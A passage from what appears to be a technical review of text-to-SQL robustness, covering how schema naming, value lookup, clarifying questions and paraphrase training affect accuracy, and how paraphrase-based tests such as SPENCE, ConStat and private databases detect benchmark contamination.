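| DeepSeek | 33.9% | 47.4% |

These scores measure agreement rather than accuracy, because there were no gold answers and a model could agree with itself by making the same mistake twice. They also don't show how much variation comes from the schema alone. The researchers ran each question only once per schema, so comparing a schema with itself meant comparing a result with itself. In one case, two schemas had identical tables for the question, yet DeepSeek answered correctly on only one. A second run on each schema would have provided a baseline for how much results vary between runs.

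The individual errors are more informative. A model was asked, in the same words on two schemas, how often consumers had viewed each creator's content. It handled the request on the first schema, returning 2,843 creators, but returned only 1,480 on the second. The second schema had no table whose name matched the word "creator", so the model used the table of streamers, who are just one kind of creator.

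Other disagreements come from ambiguity in the questions. "How many clips were derived from each live stream?" doesn't specify whether to list streams with no clips. Claude included them on one schema and left them out on another, where the most convenient table contained only streams with clips. An underspecified request can therefore cause no trouble until the schema changes.

For the retail data, Kanchinadam and colleagues gave the models the original description of products, customers and their relationships, and explained how each schema represented them. This reduced average disagreement from about 28% to about 10%. The researchers point out that such information is rarely available in practice, but the result suggests that better documentation can repair some failures that look like trouble with language.

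A tester can use the same idea as a control for paraphrases in SQL. If a model fails on a paraphrase that says "clients" where the table is named "Customer", the tester can rename the table to match and keep the request unchanged. If the model then succeeds, it could interpret the sentence but couldn't connect it to the schema. If it still fails, the name was not the main obstacle.

### Looking values up

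Lookup repairs failures that come from unknown values. JiraAnchor looks up a value in one call, which works when the user's phrase resembles the stored value in meaning. Abbreviations are harder to match. *DIVER* (Nan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a database that stores "state special school" as "SSS". Its system splits a question into parts, guesses where the database might store each one, checks with a query and revises the guess. It then writes its findings as hints for an ordinary text-to-SQL model. This raised accuracy by up to 10.8 points for models that had no hints from human experts.

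Neither system can supply a condition that the user left out. For example, no list of stored values contains the number of days after which a feature is "stale".

### Asking the user

When a request lacks information, the natural repair is for the model to ask the user for it. Murali and colleagues didn't test this, since their prompt told the agent to make reasonable assumptions instead of asking. Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Beyond Correctness* on underspecified SQL requests, with Claude Opus 4.8 as both the assistant and a simulated user. On 171 requests from the BIRD-Interact benchmark, accuracy rose from 22.8% in a single pass to 74.3% when the model could explore the database and ask questions.

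That is a much larger gain than the Jira agent's, but the requests were chosen to show what clarification can do. The researchers kept only the 171 of 300 requests that the model could solve once it had all the missing facts. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of ambiguity, but it removes most of the failures that no question could have prevented. The single-pass model also couldn't explore the database, so questions may not explain the whole gain.

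Asking more questions improved accuracy, with diminishing returns. Accuracy was 64.9% when the researchers told the model to ask two questions and 88.9% when they told it to ask ten. In the second case the model asked nine or ten questions per request, but only about half addressed a known ambiguity. The others concerned minor points or things the user couldn't answer. Unlike a simulated user, someone who types "Stale new features" may lose patience, answering one question but abandoning the search at the fourth.

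A correct answer also doesn't prove that the model had the information it needed. When it could choose how many questions to ask, it answered 74.3% of requests correctly, but in 40.4% of all requests it was correct without asking about at least one known ambiguity. It may have guessed correctly or found evidence in the database. Li and colleagues then required the model to keep a list of planned questions and either ask or deliberately drop each one before answering. The share of requests that it answered correctly after covering every ambiguity rose from 33.9% to 49.1%. On a second set of 225 requests, the list improved coverage, but accuracy stayed at 67.1%.

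Letting a model search or ask questions may not be enough to fix a failure. *CYPHERTURN* (2026) tested models in conversations about graph databases and gave them a budget of actions, including searching for values and asking the user. The strongest models used about two actions per turn regardless of the budget, and extra actions helped them little.

### Training on paraphrases

Training is the most direct response to true misreading. Dave and colleagues recommend fine-tuning models on paraphrases that a language model writes from gold queries. Sterbentz, Cushing and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *RingSQL*. They generated SQL queries with stiff questions from templates, had GPT-4o mini rephrase the questions, and trained the same small model on each set of questions, keeping the queries identical. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 68.0% before training, 70.0% after training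 on the template questions and 72.7% after training on the rephrased ones.

Average accuracy can improve without the gap shrinking. One of the six benchmarks is Gan and colleagues' synonym version of Spider, so the published scores also show how training affected the gap between original and reworded questions. The table gives averages for four small models, with gaps calculated from unrounded scores.

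| Training data | Original Spider | Synonym version | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 66.8% | 9.6 |
| RingSQL's rephrased questions | 77.8% | 69.8% | 8.0 |
| Spider's own questions | 77.1% | 69.3% | 7.8 |
| BIRD's questions | 76.0% | 68.8% | 7.2 |

All three kinds of training narrowed the gap a little, and training on rephrased questions narrowed it no more than the others did. Spider's questions mostly name the tables and columns directly, so practice with the task probably helped more than practice with varied wording. After training on BIRD's questions, part of the narrowing came from slightly lower scores on the original Spider. These models have at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones might respond differently.

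Training can also make a model less tolerant of varied wording. *Never the Number* (2026) reports that standardising certain trigger words in a business system's training data made the model more consistent, but it accepted fewer paraphrases. Adding random noise to the inputs, however, made it better at handling malformed requests. *CYPHERTURN* reports that fine-tuning on isolated Cypher questions made models worse at following instructions in a conversation, although a Gemma model fine-tuned for Cypher scored only two points below Gemma 2 9B.

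### Telling a repair from a fit to the test

Training a model on Jackal would probably raise its score there quickly, because the model could learn that "bugs" in the benchmark often means a text search of the title. Real Jira users would then get worse results. *LLMSQL* (2025), a cleaned-up version of WikiSQL, credits fine-tuning with improving models' grasp of "dataset-specific structures and conventions". Some conventions are worth learning, such as a company's rule that "open" means an issue without a resolution, but others exist only in the benchmark.

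A prompt can also overfit the test. The Jira agent's prompt tells it to search either the title or the description, never both. That rule suits Jackal's gold queries but not most users' searches.

Nan and colleagues show how misleading such a fit can be. BIRD supplies expert-written hints that often contain pieces of the gold query. The researchers trained the CodeS-7B model with and without the hints, then tested both versions under more realistic conditions.

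| Training | Accuracy in the matching test | Accuracy without leaked answers |
|---|---|---|
| With expert hints | 57.2% | 41.7% |
| Without hints | 45.2% | 45.0% |

The model trained with hints looked 12 points better until the leaked answers disappeared, and then it was three points worse.

A tester can look for the same reversal in a wording test. The tester first needs new requests, written by different people or a different language model, for gold queries not used in the repair. If the gain shrinks sharply on these requests, the model has probably learned the first writer's style. Testing on a second Jira installation, with different component names and local rules, shows whether the repair depends on one company's data.

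The set should also include requests for which the suspected habit is wrong. For "bugs", the tester can add requests whose gold queries select the issue type. A model that has learned Jackal's convention will search the title instead and fail. For the agent loop, the tester can add searches that should return nothing, which Jackal excludes. Jackal does not penalize an agent that loosens its query after every empty result, but a user checking that no blockers remain would get a list of other issues.

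## Testing whether a model has memorised a benchmark's wording

Developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, which can include the questions and gold queries of public benchmarks. A model can therefore fit a benchmark without anyone intending it to, and the resulting inflation of its score is called contamination. Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders usually have to infer contamination from a model's answers.

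One way to test for memorisation is to paraphrase the benchmark's questions. A model that has memorised a question together with its query should do worse as the wording moves away from the original, while a model that works out the query from the meaning of the request should do about equally well on every faithful version. *SPENCE* bases a test on this difference and applies it to SQL benchmarks of different ages.

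### From ten paraphrases to one number

The four benchmarks are Spider (released in September 2018), SParC (June 2019), CoSQL (October 2019) and BIRD (May 2023). SParC and CoSQL consist of conversations. Older benchmarks have had more time to spread into training data, so the researchers expected the strongest signs of memorisation on Spider and the weakest on BIRD. The test works as follows:

1. GPT-5 receives a gold query and the database schema and writes ten new questions. In a conversation, these replace only the final question.
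2. A parser turns the original question and each new one into a dependency tree, a diagram that attaches every word to the word it depends on.
3. A program measures the tree edit distance between the original and each paraphrase, then ranks the paraphrases from 1 (closest) to 10 (furthest).
4. An embedding model compares the meanings, and the researchers discard paraphrases below a similarity threshold that they chose by looking at examples.
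5. The model under test writes SQL for the original questions and the remaining paraphrases, and both sets receive an execution accuracy.
6. For each rank, the researchers subtract the accuracy on the original questions from the accuracy on their paraphrases.

Tree edit distance is the lowest total cost of turning one tree into another by inserting, deleting or replacing words:

$$\mathrm{TED}(T_1, T_2) = \min_{e_1, \dots, e_m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathrm{cost}(e_j)$$

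The minimum is over all sequences of edits *e*<sub>1</sub>, …, *e*<sub>*m*</sub> that turn tree *T*<sub>1</sub> into tree *T*<sub>2</sub>. One of the paper's examples compares "How many singers do we have?" with "How many singers are recorded in the database?" If each edit counts as 1, the distance is 5. Three edits replace "do" with "are", "have" with "recorded" and "we" with "in", and two insert "the" and "database".

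The ranks are relative to each question, so the third paraphrase of one question may be further from its original than the eighth paraphrase of another. Even a paraphrase ranked 1 can be quite far from its original. The prompt printed in the paper doesn't include the original question, although a diagram of the method does. If GPT-5 saw only the query and the schema, even its closest paraphrase was a new sentence that happened to resemble the original.

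Step 6 matters because the similarity filter removes more paraphrases of short questions than of long ones, so different ranks cover different questions. Let *S*<sub>*k*</sub> be the set of questions whose paraphrase at rank *k* survives. With *c* equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the change in accuracy at that rank is:

$$\Delta_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|} \sum_{i \in S_k} \left(c_{i,k} - c_{i,\mathrm{orig}}\right)$$

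Kendall's τ, which the report used earlier to compare rankings of models, then summarises the ten changes in one number. Here it measures how consistently accuracy falls as the rank rises. Suppose a test with only five ranks gives these results:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy (points) | −1 | −3 | −2 | −6 | −9 |

Five ranks make ten pairs. In nine of them, the further paraphrase has the worse result. The exception is the pair of ranks 2 and 3. So:

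$$\tau = \frac{1 - 9}{10} = -0.8$$

τ would be −1 for a perfectly steady decline and about 0 for no trend. It would still be −0.8 if every loss in the table were a tenth as large, so readers also need to consider the size of the losses.

### A steep decline on Spider and little on BIRD

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and two open-weight OpenAI models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. The table gives the average τ for the six models.

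| Benchmark | Pattern of losses | τ, all ranks | τ, ranks 3 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | From rank 1, exceeding 10 points for every model at the furthest ranks | −0.89 | −0.88 |
| SParC | From about rank 4, exceeding 10 points for some models | −0.76 | −0.63 |
| CoSQL | From about rank 6, smaller than on Spider | −0.71 | −0.64 |
| BIRD | Close to zero, with small gains at the first ranks | −0.35 | −0.37 |

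The order matches the release dates. But with only four benchmarks, the averages would fall into this order by chance one time in 24.

The results for individual models are also uncertain because each τ summarises just ten numbers. For GPT-4o mini, the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.00 to −0.35 on Spider and from −0.82 to 0.53 on BIRD, so the two intervals overlap. BIRD shows some of the pattern too, since all six models have a negative τ there and the interval for GPT-OSS-120B, from −0.85 to −0.02, excludes zero.

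The shape of the decline doesn't quite fit the memorisation account. *SPENCE* describes the mark of contamination as unusual stability near the original wording followed by a sharp fall. SParC and CoSQL fit that description better than Spider, where accuracy dropped at once. Spider's closest paraphrases may already have been too different for the models to recognise. But if the models failed to recognise the paraphrases at rank 1, memorisation alone wouldn't explain why accuracy kept falling until rank 10.

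### What the controls rule out

The researchers checked four other explanations for the decline. Their main argument against all of them is that accuracy barely fell on BIRD, which has the most complex queries of the four benchmarks. If models simply struggled with paraphrases, accuracy should have fallen on every benchmark.

**Length.** Longer questions might be harder. However, paraphrases at ranks 1, 5 and 10 had similar lengths.

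**Word overlap.** Distant paraphrases tend to share fewer words with the original, so vocabulary rather than sentence structure might cause the losses. The researchers measured overlap with the Jaccard score, the number of words two questions share divided by the number of different words they contain in total:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The two questions about singers share three of eleven words, which gives an overlap score of 0.27. GPT-4o mini's accuracy still declined with rank among paraphrases that scored below 0.2 and among those that scored between 0.2 and 0.4. This is good evidence that overlap with the original isn't the only cause of the decline, although neither group includes paraphrases that keep most of the original words.

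A paraphrase might disrupt schema linking by losing the words that point to tables and columns. The researchers inspected several failures and found those words intact. They don't report how many they inspected, so this is the weakest of the four checks.

**The paraphrase writer.** GPT-5's style might cause the trouble. The researchers repeated the Spider test with paraphrases by Llama 4 Maverick, and accuracy again fell as the rank rose:

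| Model | Original questions | Rank 10, Llama 4 paraphrases | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 77.1% | 69.1% | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 68.4% | 8.0 |
| o3-mini | 76.4% | 70.2% | 6.2 |

The decline doesn't depend on having GPT-5 write the paraphrases, though its size may. With GPT-5's paraphrases, every model lost more than 10 points at the furthest ranks. If memorised wording were the only cause, paraphrases equally far from the originals should produce similar declines, whoever wrote them.

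### How the benchmarks differ besides age

The argument depends mostly on the comparison with BIRD, so any other differences between BIRD and the other benchmarks matter. Spider, SParC and CoSQL share their databases and much of their research team, so the test in effect compares one group of related benchmarks with a single benchmark from outside that group.

*Agentic-SQL Revisited* (2026) reports that BIRD has larger schemas and more realistic data than Spider, and that it supplies each question with a note of outside knowledge. It also reports that models typically fail on Spider when composing the SQL, and on BIRD when connecting the request to the database. Rewording a question changes neither the database nor the note, so a model that fails mostly because of them may do about as well on the paraphrase as on the original, whether or not it has memorised anything.

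Spider's questions also resemble SQL more closely than most people's questions do. One asks for "all distinct countries" of singers above a certain age, and the gold query begins `SELECT DISTINCT Country`. Three paraphrases that ask for the same list say "unique" or "different" instead, and the model left out `DISTINCT` each time. It kept the keyword for a fourth, which asks for the number of countries. Removing a word that is also an SQL keyword could lower the accuracy of a model that had never seen Spider. The control for word overlap doesn't test this, because it compares a paraphrase with the original question and not with the gold query. Also ranking the paraphrases by their distance from the gold query would help to separate this effect from memorisation.

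Release dates are a rough guide to exposure. BIRD came out in May 2023. According to *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025), the training data of o3-mini extend to October 2023 and those of Llama 3.3 70B to December 2023. Both models could therefore have seen BIRD, though for less time and in fewer copies than an older benchmark.

Zhang, Dev and their co-workers also show that a pattern based on dates can easily disappear. They made two kinds of questions from the same scientific papers. On fill-in-the-blank questions taken from the abstracts, models mostly did worse with papers published after their training data ended, as expected if they remembered the earlier ones. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, fell from 48.1% to 42.9%. On 1,643 questions that a language model had written from the papers' theorems, accuracy was instead about two points higher for the later papers. The papers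 and their dates were the same, so the difference must come from how the questions were made. BIRD's weak decline could likewise reflect how its questions and their paraphrases were written.

### Faulty paraphrases and helpful ones

Some of the paraphrases ask for something different from the original question. One version of the question about singers begins "From how many unique countries", which calls for a number instead of a list. The model counted the countries, as asked, and was marked wrong. Because this is a rank-8 paraphrase, the failure adds to the apparent effect of distance.

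To estimate how common such errors are, the researchers had people compare 300 Spider paraphrases with their originals, 100 each at ranks 1, 5 and 10. The reviewers judged more than 85% equivalent. The rest could account for much of the loss at any single rank. But the researchers found no trend across ranks, and a constant share of faulty paraphrases can't produce a steady decline. Faulty paraphrases may still contribute to the decline, because 100 paraphrases per rank might not reveal a difference of nearly ten points.

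On BIRD, the paraphrases may be better than the original questions. A question written from the gold query can be clearer than a vague original, and can match the query even when the original doesn't. This may also explain why Safarzadeh and colleagues, an overlapping team, found only a small loss on BIRD.

In one printed example, a BIRD question asks how many "active and closed District Community Day Schools" there are in the county of Alpine. All ten paraphrases ask about active or closed schools and leave out "District Community Day". GPT-5 is unlikely to have overlooked the same condition ten times, so the gold query probably omits it. If so, a model that translated every version faithfully would fail on the original and pass on all ten paraphrases.

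Clearer paraphrases could hide a loss on BIRD, but they explain the missing slope less convincingly. If they raise all ten results equally, τ does not change. To flatten the slope, they would have to help more at the distant ranks or make the models less dependent on sentence structure.

### A failure with a simpler explanation

*SPENCE* illustrates the effect of rewording on BIRD with a question about the average number of schools that opened each month in Alameda County in 1980. The model counted the schools and divided by `12.0` for the original wording, but by `12` for the paraphrase at rank 9. The researchers point to another difference, which is that the second query matches the start of the date as text instead of extracting the year. Both filters should select the same schools here, because the date function in the first query also works only on dates that start with the year.

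The missing decimal could change the answer on its own. BIRD mostly uses the database program SQLite, which drops the remainder when it divides one whole number by another. If 17 schools opened, dividing by `12.0` gives about 1.42, but dividing by `12` gives 1. A model could make this mistake with any wording, and the researchers ran the main test at a setting that lets answers vary between runs, so chance may well explain this example. Chance doesn't explain the overall decline, because two models showed the same overall trend when tested at a setting that minimises this variation.

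The other answers to the same question don't get steadily worse with distance from the original wording. The model didn't divide by 12 on the closest paraphrase. It divided correctly on the paraphrase at rank 8 but didn't restrict the search to Alameda County.

Models also change their answers when memorisation is unlikely to be the reason. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models paraphrased questions about facts and mathematics, with deliberate randomness turned off. Average accuracy usually changed by less than five points, but on some tests more than a fifth of the individual verdicts changed. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, GPT-4.1's majority answer across each question's wordings was wrong for 5.8% of the questions it had answered correctly in their original form, and right for 13.5% of those it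 had got wrong.

If a model has memorised only the original wording, paraphrasing can turn right answers into wrong ones but shouldn't turn wrong answers into right ones. The gains therefore need another explanation, such as a general sensitivity to wording. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, found lower accuracy on paraphrased science questions and left open whether memorisation or brittleness caused the drop. Counting changes in both directions at each rank would make such tests more informative. General sensitivity could cause many individual failures on Spider, but it doesn't by itself explain a steady net loss.

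### Memorised words and memorised problems

A model may also remember what a benchmark asks without depending on its exact words. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, define contamination by its effect, as a high score that doesn't carry over to a similar test. They distinguish three kinds:

| Kind of contamination | The high score doesn't carry over to |
|---|---|
| Wording-level ("syntax-specific") | Rephrased versions of the same questions |
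| Sample-level | New questions of the same type |
| Benchmark-level | Other benchmarks for the same task |

*SPENCE* tests only for the first kind. ConStat can test for all three, and it corrects for the possibility that the second test is simply harder. It first gives both tests to a set of reference models and fits a curve *H* that predicts a model's score on the original benchmark from its score on the new one. The estimated contamination of a model *M* is its actual score minus the predicted one:

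$$\delta = S_{\mathrm{orig}}(M) - H\big(S_{\mathrm{new}}(M)\big)$$

In one illustration, a model scores 60% on the new test and 72% on the original benchmark. Based on the reference models, its expected score on the original is 37%, so the estimated inflation is 35 points.

This correction would change the interpretation of the Spider results, where all six models declined, with τ between −0.78 and −0.96. If the models served as references for one another, ConStat would attribute most of their shared loss to harder paraphrases. That would be correct if the paraphrases were faulty or less explicit, but not if all six models had memorised Spider, because the method measures contamination only relative to the reference models. The published scores are not enough to determine which is the case.

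Dekoninck and colleagues applied their test to 20 reference models on four general benchmarks, none of which involves SQL. They found no wording-level contamination, but they found five cases of sample-level contamination, with estimated effects of about 3 to 8 points. They also deliberately contaminated some models. Among those trained on test questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the estimated effect was on average 2.28 times as large at the sample level as at the wording level. Most of the models that the wording test missed had either trained on rephrased questions or seen the questions only once.

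Training on rephrased benchmark questions can inflate scores. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reports that models trained this way matched GPT-4, then a leading model, on three benchmarks. Such a model might do equally well on the original wording and on ten paraphrases. The similar scores across wordings on BIRD are therefore evidence against memorised wording, but they don't rule out contamination.

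### Fresh questions and private databases

New questions can reveal contamination that paraphrases miss, because no model can have memorised their answers. For SPENCE, the most useful addition would be new questions about Spider's databases, written in Spider's style and paraphrased in the same way. A tester could then compare the losses:

$$\text{effect of memorised wording} \approx (A_{\mathrm{old}} - A_{\mathrm{old,par}}) - (A_{\mathrm{new}} - A_{\mathrm{new,par}})$$

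Suppose paraphrasing lowers accuracy by 12 points on the old questions and 9 on the new ones. Memorised wording would explain about 3 points, and the other 9 would come from the paraphrases themselves or the model's general sensitivity to wording. This design keeps the databases and the paraphrase writer the same, so it avoids most of the problems of comparing Spider with BIRD.

Even new questions may not be a clean baseline. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, trained the open model Olmo 3 on reworded duplicates of half the items in a reasoning benchmark called MuSR. Accuracy rose by about 20 points both on that half and on the other half, which the model hadn't seen. At a more realistic rate of about four duplicates per 10,000 training items, accuracy on unseen items rose by 10 to 11 points. Accuracy on related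 benchmarks mostly stayed the same. Training on reworded Spider questions could likewise raise accuracy on new questions that imitate Spider, and the calculation above would then underestimate the contamination.

A private database goes further because its tables and columns are new as well. Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Data Contamination of Large Language Models*, built one such test, called Termite, with 202 questions about ten handmade databases. They matched it to Spider in size, style and query difficulty, and ten people who knew SQL found the two about equally easy. The files are encrypted to keep them out of training data by accident. GPT-3.5, an old model by now, scored as follows:

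| Difficulty | Spider | Termite |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90.1% | 74.0% |
| Medium | 77.2% | 67.1% |
| Hard | 48.8% | 28.3% |
| Extra hard | 30.9% | 31.1% |

The differences are uncertain because scores varied widely between databases and there were only ten databases. Two further experiments make memorisation more plausible. When Ranaldi and colleagues hid a quarter of the column names, GPT-3.5 restored 33% of them on Spider and 13% on Termite. When they removed the sample data and the declared links between tables, accuracy on easy questions fell by 12 points on Termite but didn't fall on Spider. GPT-3.5 may have memorised how Spider's tables are linked. A paraphrase test could miss this knowledge entirely, because knowing the links helps with every wording of a question.

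Contamination can also make the gap in scores between versions look too small. Jackal publishes its literal, paraphrased and terse versions alongside their gold queries. A model trained on all of them could learn which query belongs to "Large-scale tasks" without getting better at understanding loose requests in general. A tester can check for this by keeping some paraphrases unpublished, or by writing new ones for a private Jira installation, and comparing scores on them with scores on the public versions.
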